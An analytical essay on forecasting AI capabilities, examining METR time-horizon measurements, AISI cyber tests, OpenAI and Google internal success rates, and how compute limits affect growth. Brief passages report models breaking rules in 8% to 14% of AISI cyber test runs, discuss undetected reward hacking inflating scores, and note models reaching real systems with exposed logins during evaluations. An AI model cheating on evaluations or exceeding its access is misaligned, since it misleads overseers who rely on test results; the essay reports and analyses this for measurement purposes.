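Another objection is that the models mostly recognise kinds of flaws that people have already described, many of which appear in their training data. High scores on tests built from older flaws don't answer this, since a model may have learned about those flaws in training. Previously unknown flaws are better evidence. GPT-6 Astra found and used two during one evaluation, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI says it has disclosed both to the software's maintainers. But a new flaw can still be of a familiar kind, so these two cases don't refute the objection.

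The results from Zero Energy are further evidence against the strong form of the objection. The range had no planted route to find, and the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

Outside the laboratory, though, AI agents have mostly used familiar methods. Over the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). In November the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Attackers have little reason to seek new methods while the old ones work, so these cases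 are better evidence of the state of defences than of the limits of the models.

Undetected cheating could also inflate the test scores. AISI found that models broke the rules in 8% to 14% of its cyber test runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, so cheating is more likely to have raised scores in general than to have caused their growth.

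### Whether the curve is bending

Carlini argues that the results so far show no sign that growth in this ability is slowing, though he accepts that it must end at some point. When he ran the same kind of search with models from six to eight months earlier, they found only a small fraction of the flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 did.

The evidence since then supports him. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's trend in the spring, and in the autumn the Astra models solved a range that AISI had expected to remain unsolved for much longer. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign of a slowdown. Models that anyone can download are also catching up with the best closed models. AISI found that their lag on cyber tasks was about four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

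However, a slowdown would now be hard to detect with AISI's older tests. The best models solve nearly all of its longest challenges, and GPT-6.2 Astra already scores 12 out of 12, so it can improve only in speed or cost. On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra left more than half of the hard challenges and all of the elite ones unsolved. If the next few models make little progress on those, that would be the first good evidence of a slowdown.

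## How far can the measurements be trusted?

A forecast for December 2027 needs two numbers from METR, the current time horizon and its doubling time. The doubling time is more reliable, because an error changes it only if the error affects newer models differently from older ones.

Even those errors have a limited effect on the growth rate estimated over several years. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the measured 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 4.6 months. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 6 hours, the doubling time was 5.2 months. The same error matters far more over the ten weeks between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, where halving the later model's horizon would remove nearly all of the measured growth.

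### How long the horizon is

The human times are a weak point in the data. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated 29% of the times in the January 2026 suite, including most of those for the longest tasks. From tasks with both an estimate and actual timings, METR calculated that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. One person's timing is only a little more accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of three.

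Errors of this size inflate the horizons of the best models, which depend most on the longest tasks. The longest recorded times tend to be too high, just as the top scorers in an exam tend to have had some luck on the day. METR estimated the effect by adding further random errors to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to times without errors. The correction cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

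Another error makes the horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that three people finish in an hour counts as a one-hour task even if two others give up after an afternoon. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the result. METR's curve implies that a capable model almost never fails a very short task, but real models occasionally do. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

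The 50% and 80% horizons both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers (METR, 2026), so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. A model that gets better at tasks it rarely solves can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon, even though it has not become worse at anything.

The shortage of long tasks adds to these problems. No task in the January suite takes longer than 30 hours, and a handful of tasks can decide the result for a leading model. About 15% of the suite is public, including five open-ended machine learning problems from a collection called RE-Bench. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench problems.

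One explanation could be that the model had seen those problems in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model also does well on other code-optimisation tasks, so METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

| Treatment of the data for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
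|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

All of the 50% figures lie within METR's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside it. METR thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of statistical method. The forty-hour horizon from November 2026 probably has errors of a similar size, since it also depends mostly on estimated human times. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the problem in that update's title, which describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

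Reward hacking can bias the measured horizon in either direction. If reviewers miss a case, a failure counts as a success and the horizon comes out too long. If they reject a run in which the agent cheated on a task it could have solved honestly, the horizon comes out too short. Both mistakes are probably more common on long tasks, where the agent has more chances to find a shortcut and reviewers have more to read.

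Even a modest amount of undetected cheating would noticeably inflate a model's measured time horizon, because success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer. If cheating turned 8% of a model's runs on long tasks from failures into passes, and its success rate fell with task length as Claude Opus 4.6's does, its measured 50% horizon would be about 1.7 times too long. That 8% is the lower end of the range AISI found for rule-breaking in its cyber tests. Cheating would distort the measured growth rate only if newer models cheated more often or hid it better.

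### How fast it grows

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler ran the most direct test of whether errors in those times affect the growth rate, allowing for failed attempts, tasks that only one or two people had completed, and tasks whose times were estimates. The intervals around the horizons became 14% wider, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%, which is less than two weeks for a doubling time of 4.3 months.

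The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the measurements have a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people doing the same task. That would happen if METR's testers were unusually slow or unusually fast.

Stronger programmers may have taken on the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks. The newest models' horizons would then be underestimated, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias but has asked METR for the necessary data.

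The growth rate also depends on how the horizon is defined. The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR tested. The horizon doubled every 1.9 months by this definition, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The doubling time is 1.9 months under one definition and 6.8 months under another, though both describe the same models making the same progress. The figures differ because people also fail more often as tasks get longer, but their success rate falls more slowly than the models' does. The two success curves cross at a shallow angle, so a small improvement in a model moves the crossing point a long way. Neither figure measures the speed of AI progress in general.

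Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different trends to the data from the January suite. They matched the past about equally well but gave very different predictions. The data can therefore establish that horizons have doubled every few months, but they give little evidence about whether the doubling will continue.

### Whether every doubling is the same improvement

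METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line between task length and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. The spline could bend to fit the data but could not slope downwards, so a longer task could never count as easier on average.

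All 26 AIs shared the same spline, a type of flexible curve. METR had earlier tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each AI, but this didn't improve on its standard method, probably because a single AI provides too little data.

Nguyen and Fithian built a second version using item-response theory. An exam board can use this method to work out how hard each question is and how able each student is from the record of who answered what correctly. Here the AIs are the students and the tasks are the questions. This version allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, as METR's tasks clearly do.

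Both versions showed the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, which makes a tenfold jump within that range much easier than later tenfold jumps. Elsewhere the curve was close to a straight line.

A flexible curve can always fit old data better, so Nguyen and Fithian checked its predictions on tasks that had not been used to fit it. They sorted the tasks into 79 families of similar problems, divided the families into five groups, and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both versions of the curve predicted the results better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from six AIs, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, all the curves nearly coincided, so the correction hardly affects recent horizons.

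The reanalysis also supports METR's trend. Item-response theory gives each AI an ability score, and a one-point difference in ability always corresponds to the same change in the log-odds of success on a given task. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, with a squared correlation of 0.996. They matched METR's horizons more closely than the improved horizons did. METR's trend line therefore follows a broad measure of success on the suite very well, even where the horizons in minutes are wrong.

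Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows what the curve looks like for tasks longer than about 30 hours. It could flatten again or become steeper. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a reason to expect it to flatten. A one-hour task, such as debugging a failing test, is almost impossible to divide among several people because each step depends on the result of the last, while a month-long project is much easier to divide. If most month-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length.

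Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing up a project is itself hard. Splitting a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, since that leaves out work people can do in parallel.

If difficulty levels off for tasks longer than a week, a small improvement in the models could raise the measured horizon from 40 hours to several hundred. If difficulty rises more steeply instead, the horizon could appear to stall while the models improve as fast as before.

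### The missing scale

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI progress has this problem. To tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, we need a scale whose steps are all the same size, like degrees Celsius. Test scores don't provide one. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

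Lewis applies this to the two best-known measures of AI progress. The ECI has risen in a fairly straight line, while the time horizon in hours curves steeply upwards. He regards them as the same trend plotted on different vertical scales. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which added 6 hours 40 minutes, would be larger than all the progress before it. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is a little over one doubling, and the measurements cannot show which scale is right.

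Lewis also questions whether the ECI and the time horizon support each other. Benchmark designers choose problems that distinguish between current models, so the tests change along with the models. A change in how benchmarks are built could look like a change in the pace of AI progress. He suggests that the speed-up since 2024 may come from a measurement error that both indices share.

METR conceded part of the general point in its March note on modelling choices, which called the time people need "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model. But its figures can be useful without a universal scale of capability. A forecast that agents will complete month-long tasks by a certain date is about those tasks, and someone can check it by giving agents the tasks. Lewis's argument does rule out the assumption that the next doubling will take as much progress as the last.

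His explanation for the 2024 speed-up is harder to accept. METR measured all the models since 2023 on the same January suite, so changes to the tests can't have caused the speed-up in that series. Uneven spacing of difficulty within the suite could have, but the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes should have had the opposite effect, making growth look faster before 2025 than afterwards.

### Half-lives

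A simple theory of how agents fail would make it possible to work out the horizon at any success rate from the 50% horizon alone. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed one in 2025. He noticed that METR's early results roughly fit a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human time, however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so an agent would have a half-life, equal to its 50% horizon *h*. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* would be

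*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete half of all 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. For a success rate *q*, the horizon is *h* · log₂(1/*q*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. At 80% this gives 0.32*h*, or just under four hours in this example. At 99% it gives *h*/69, or about ten minutes.

Later measurements did not fit the theory. It predicts that Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 25% chance of completing a 24-hour task. The model's measured 80% horizon is far shorter, and METR's curve puts its chance on a 24-hour task at 40%. Success falls faster than the theory predicts on short tasks and more slowly on long ones.

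Other researchers fitted curves that allow the hazard to change, and it seemed to fall as the task went on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao quotes Ord's revised view from 2026, that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that got through the first hours without failing would have a good chance of finishing.

METR's curve compares different tasks, so it cannot support the conclusion that the hazard (the agent's chance of failing at each moment) falls during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant on every task. The average success rate would be 75% for one-hour tasks, 62% for two-hour tasks, 52% for four-hour tasks and 47% for eight-hour tasks. The decline slows because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at four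 hours, and its success on easy tasks falls only slightly as they get longer. Someone who saw only the averages would think that the hazard fell during each task.

Zhao proves that if the 80% horizon on a curve of METR's type is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 is about a tenth, so the proof covers its curve.

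Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if tasks of the same length were equally hard, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at the same task would have been all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so tasks of the same length must differ greatly in how hard they are for a given model. This also limits how much retrying helps, since an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again.

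Estimating the hazard from repeated attempts requires assuming that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models, using artificial tasks whose steps a program could check one by one. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, the models did worse on the first half, even though those steps were the same as in the shorter task. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. The experiments show that the assumption can fail, but not by how much it fails in real software projects.

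There is no trustworthy way to calculate a horizon for very high reliability. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, assuming a constant failure rate throughout a task gives a 99% horizon of ten minutes, while extending METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives about 20 seconds. Moss found that even the 80% horizon changes about tenfold depending on whether it describes a task of typical difficulty for its length or a random task of that length.

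The growth rate does not depend on settling this. As long as the curve keeps about the same shape from one generation of models to the next, the horizons at all success rates grow at the same rate.

### The choice of tasks

Statistical corrections cannot fix a suite that contains the wrong tasks. METR has supported its trend by pointing to similar trends on other benchmarks, but Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's chart, doesn't accept them as independent evidence. In a discussion on the website of the AI publication Transformer, he argued that these benchmarks have the same faults as METR's suite and sometimes worse ones. He said that the people who label the tasks guess how long many of them take humans, that the tasks are unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models intensively for all of them. If the benchmarks do share these faults, their similar trends add little support for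 METR's.

METR has answered some of these objections. Its comparison of public and private tasks makes it unlikely that models do well mainly because they have seen the tasks, although companies can still train on similar ones. Its November suite includes work that requires judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Errors in guesses of how long tasks take humans would create a false growth rate only if they steadily grew or shrank with task length.

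Witkin's argument about training is stronger. Reinforcement learning favours problems that a program can score, so every benchmark made of such problems will show the gains. METR has also found that its method does not work well in every domain. When it tried to measure horizons for understanding video, the time a task took people was a poor predictor of whether models would succeed, and METR questioned whether a horizon made sense there.

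### Which conclusions about growth hold

The reanalyses leave little doubt that the horizon on software tasks that a program can score has grown exponentially since 2019, at a rate of at least threefold a year. An error in the horizon's length affects a forecast less than its size suggests. A 2.3-fold error equals 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date at which agents reach a given task length by about four months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about eight if it doubles every seven. Even a tenfold error would shift the date by only a year at the faster rate.

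The speed-up since 2024 is probably real too, but the data do not support finer distinctions. METR's doubling times of 4.3 and 3.6 months differ by about 16%, and how human times are treated can alone account for up to 10%. One new model with a horizon twice as long as expected is also weak evidence of a change in the trend.

For the 50% horizon to be 400 hours at the end of 2027, models would have to keep improving at the present rate, and difficulty would have to keep rising with task length as it has so far. No existing data test the second condition.

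## Do the gains on tests carry over to real work?

METR's forty-hour horizon comes from tasks prepared for testing, mostly with complete instructions and a clear way to score the result. Work inside a company often has neither. In October 2026, AI agents working without human help at OpenAI finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. If a model has a forty-hour horizon and its success rate falls with task length as Claude Opus 4.6's does, it should finish about 83% of two-to-four-hour tasks.

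### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The 46% comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which estimates unassisted success, the share of delegated tasks that an agent finishes without anyone intervening. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates for two task lengths.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
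|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, an earlier report with the same main title, described the basic method. An AI classifier searched the researchers' sessions with coding agents for evidence of whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those whose outcome remained uncertain. It updated the method for the November comparison, so the rates in the two reports may not match exactly.

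These measurements are rougher than METR's. The human times are estimates, and the classifier can misread a session. Leaving out the uncertain cases may also make the rates too high, because success is hardest to judge on vague tasks, and agents tend to do worse on them.

But unassisted success is a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI used a looser standard when it announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

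The kind of task matters as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users (inference and serving). The other 75% of inference and serving tasks include some that an agent finished after a person corrected it, so Udinmwen (2026) overstates the problem in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* by calling this a 75% failure rate.

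Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The complaints included bad code and faulty analysis. A classifier could easily miss such faults if the code runs and nobody objects during the session.

Some evidence of real usefulness doesn't depend on the classifier. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in a main internal channel for technical help also fell, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people.

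### Google's code changes

Google has published less detail. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on that model, concludes that AI has automated some parts of the company's AI research and development. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the agent or contribute to the work.

That leaves about 12% with no human contribution, far below OpenAI's 46%, but the two companies count different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of tasks that the agent finished alone, out of those someone chose to hand over. Google counts code changes, and includes a change in the 88% even if the person's contribution was small or unnecessary. Its figure reflects how Google's engineers work with agents more than what the agents could do alone.

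### Passing the tests and passing review

AI agents succeed less often in real work partly because companies want more from code than passing tests. METR studied this in early 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source projects. The benchmark counts an agent's change as correct if the project's tests pass. METR showed nearly 300 AI-written changes to four maintainers of three of these projects and asked which they would accept.

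The maintainers would have refused about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the refused changes broke other code or did not solve the problem, and others were too poorly written. Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those, and the figure of about half is adjusted for this.

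The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer models may do better. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR found signs that the maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than the test scores, but considered that result only suggestive.

A refusal rate of this size has a large effect on a time horizon. Suppose reviewers refuse half of all changes that pass the tests, however long the task. An agent would then need to pass the tests every time to have half of its work accepted, and it can come close to that only on very short tasks. Its 50% horizon for accepted work would shrink from hours to minutes or less, even though half of the changes that passed were good enough to use.

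One example of such a review comes from Google. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how the model worked unattended for 11 hours on Google's open-source kit for building agents, which has about 205,000 lines of code and nearly 17,000 unit tests. Its task was to find causes of slowness that involve several files at once. Two of the resulting optimisations shipped, cutting the time to prepare a long session by about 40% and making the package load 21% faster from a cold start. The engineers rejected four others.

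By a strict count, most of the model's proposals failed, but Google got a faster product after one night of computing and some hours of review. Google chose this demonstration for the model's launch, so we can't infer from it how often such runs produce useful results.

### Work that no program can score

METR's November update includes two kinds of task in which success depends on judgment. In one, models design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers score the designs. In the other, models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

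The models are nevertheless improving. Newsroom America reports that METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, and those of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Faisal's summary is harsher, saying that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. In both accounts, the best models are close to METR's pass mark but have not yet produced a design that its staff would use.

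Two verbal grades a year apart can't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Each result takes an expert's time, and experts may disagree about it. There is good evidence that models are worse at this kind of work than at coding, but hardly any about whether the gap is growing.

### Naam's comparison

Naam argues from the companies' own figures that forecasts based on METR's chart are wrong. He converts the success rates into horizons and compares them with horizons reconstructed from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models at 80% success, the reconstructed horizon is 33 times as long as the one observed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one observed inside Google. For the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of a rapid path to superintelligence, the ratios are 111 and 114.

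The frontier reconstruction of 26.7 hours is 133 times his estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, so his 80% horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The estimate for OpenAI is reasonable. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two October rates, using the geometric midpoint of each band, gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. METR's figure of forty hours is 18 times that 50% horizon.

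Critics have replied that Naam's benchmark horizons are reconstructions. This is a good objection to the ratio of 133, which depends on a frontier figure well above what METR found in November, but it does little to weaken the ratio of 33. That ratio implies a benchmark horizon of about six and a half hours (33 times 12 minutes), which is within the 4 to 10 hours that METR's November results imply at 80% success. Using METR's figures instead would still give a ratio between 20 and 50.

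The wide gap in horizons also makes the difference in performance look larger than it is. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate produces a huge drop in the horizon. METR's results would suggest a success rate of 83% on two-to-four-hour tasks, while OpenAI observed 46%. For someone deciding whether to delegate a task of that length, those two rates and the effort of checking the result matter more than the gap in horizons.

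### Why the horizons are so far apart

Some delegated tasks are impossible for anyone. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a bug that never existed, or to find a result that isn't in the data. METR removes broken tasks from its test suite, but real work still includes them.

Impossible tasks lower the measured horizon most when the required success rate is high. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, and none would have an 80% horizon. If the share were 15%, leaving those tasks out would raise OpenAI's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 34, and its 50% horizon from 2 hours 13 minutes to about three and a half hours.

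Impossible tasks explain part of the gap, but not most of it. To account for the whole drop from 83% to 46%, about 44% of the two-to-four-hour tasks would have to be impossible, and more than half of the longer ones. Shares that high are hard to believe. When researchers asked agents to monitor training runs, the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks alone, so at most 21% can have been impossible.

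The two sources also count hours differently, which may matter more. METR's times come from newcomers to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own software. OpenAI's bands are estimates of how long "a human" would take. If that means a researcher who already knows the code, the 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes on OpenAI's tasks could be 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale. The upper end would close the gap with METR at 50% success.

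The range comes from a small number of tasks at METR, and OpenAI does not explain whose time its estimates represent, so this remains a possibility. Even if it is true, the shorter horizon is the relevant one for a company hoping to replace its own staff's labour, because its engineers already know the code.

The remaining gap probably exists because instructions at work leave things out, the code has to fit with what colleagues are building, and reviewers reject some code that passes the tests. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on the easier and more verifiable ones in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret the difference.

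### How fast real work is catching up

Naam also claims that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, AI's horizon is both shorter and growing more slowly on real work than on tests, and the difference would compound through 2027.

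The rates for March and October allow a rough check. Fitting METR's formula to each month gives the following horizons.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 h 34 min | 5 h 39 min | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

At 80% success, the time horizon barely changed, which fits Naam's account. At 50%, it doubled every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. At 35%, which is close to the success rates OpenAI reported, it doubled about as fast as METR's horizon.

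The 80% row is the least reliable, because it extrapolates from success rates on tasks of two to eight hours to tasks of about 15 minutes. A small change in one rate can alter it greatly. If agents had succeeded at 15% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have doubled every 4.5 months and the 50% horizon every 3.6 months. An AI classifier's estimates could easily be off by two percentage points. More bands of task length would give a better estimate, but Naam's finding of slow growth covers only four months, and the same kind of error would affect it.

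Changes in what people delegate make the growth rate even more uncertain. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hold down the success rate and hide some of the progress. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. But researchers may also have learned which tasks agents handle well and how to write better instructions, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved.

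Researchers also used agents much more for monitoring training runs between January and August, the kind of task with the 79% success rate. That shift alone could have raised the average. OpenAI warns that its comparison does not isolate changes in capability, and the available figures do not show which of these effects was larger.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude leads. That share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index weights tasks by the human time they take, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

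The share of work that agents lead can jump even when capability grows steadily, so a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months doesn't necessarily mean that capability doubled faster than in METR's data. If many tasks need about the same level of ability, a model that reaches that level takes over all of them at once. Engineers also have to change their habits before an agent can lead any work, and when they do, the share rises without a new model. Still, the rise is evidence against the idea that gains on benchmarks haven't carried over to real work.

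AI thus clearly succeeds less often without help on real work than on METR's tests, but the evidence that it also improves more slowly on real work is weak. OpenAI's 50% horizon in October matched the level METR's series would have had about 15 months earlier, if METR's horizon had doubled every 3.6 months throughout. Part of that lag may come from counting hours differently.

If OpenAI's 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will grow from 2 hours 13 minutes to about 15 hours by December 2027. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 33 hours. Because of the lag, METR's chart would by then show a horizon of more than two months, but agents would finish on their own only half of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four working days, depending on the growth rate. A person would still need to step in or do the work on the other half.

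## What could make the growth stall within a year?

Every projection so far assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. That rate depends on a few inputs that AI companies have increased very quickly, above all computing power. Growth would slow if an important input stopped rising or if the companies held back on purpose, but it would take much more to stop growth completely. Even if the doubling time returned to the seven months seen from 2019 to 2025, the horizon would more than triple in a year.

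### What goes into a better model

Researchers measure computing power, or compute, in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train a leading model has grown four- to fivefold a year.

Algorithmic progress gets more capability from the same compute, and much of it consists of better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of the published training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods 3.7 times. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than a leading model needs, so the split may be different at that scale.

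Reinforcement learning adds skills that pretraining doesn't supply. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point by comparing models with almost the same pretraining loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly differ in loss but score 130 and 140 on a capability index with values close to the ECI's. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also have nearly equal losses, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If 3.7 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they did for the ECI, the ten points between the two Claude models equal almost three doublings.

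Companies can also spend more on inference by letting a model write more before it answers or work longer on a task. In AISI's security tests, a larger token budget raised the 80% horizon from 2 hours to 14.

### Why less compute would also slow the software

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to the time horizon if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two parts. In the first, the horizon depends on training compute *C* multiplied by an efficiency factor *A*, which stands for algorithmic progress. A method that makes training twice as efficient is worth as much as twice the compute. If the horizon rises as a power *γ* of this product, the growth rates add up:

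growth of horizon = *γ* · (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

The second part describes where algorithmic progress comes from. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need compute of their own, *E*. Each further improvement is harder to find than the last, so a constant number of experiments produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. In the long run, efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute:

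growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) · growth of *E*

Here *λ* measures how much additional experiments help, and *β* how quickly ideas become harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

growth of horizon = *γ* · (1 + *λ*/*β*) · growth of compute

If compute grows half as fast, the horizon grows half as fast too. A company that stopped adding compute would still find better methods for a while, but more and more slowly.

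The proportional rule requires *γ* to stay constant as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models that come in several sizes with nearly the same training methods. The horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers estimated *γ* at 0.454, so ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat at the highest compute, and they do not consider two families decisive. If *γ* falls as models grow, a compute slowdown would cause longer delays.

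The model leaves out researchers' own work. When the authors included it, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts from 2025 and found that a month-long 50% horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Both dates look too late because they start from the seven-month doubling time. Even at that rate, the forty-hour horizon METR reported in November 2026 would reach a working month in early 2028. The proportional rule doesn't depend on those dates.

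### What a compute slowdown would cost

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a rougher estimate of how much past growth in the horizon came from compute and how much from software. It uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic progress made training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.27 a year, compared with 1.50 for training compute, which grew by a factor of 4.5 a year. Software's share of the growth is therefore 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50), or 46%. The uncertainty in the efficiency estimate gives a range of 31% to 71%, and two other methods gave 52% and 40%.

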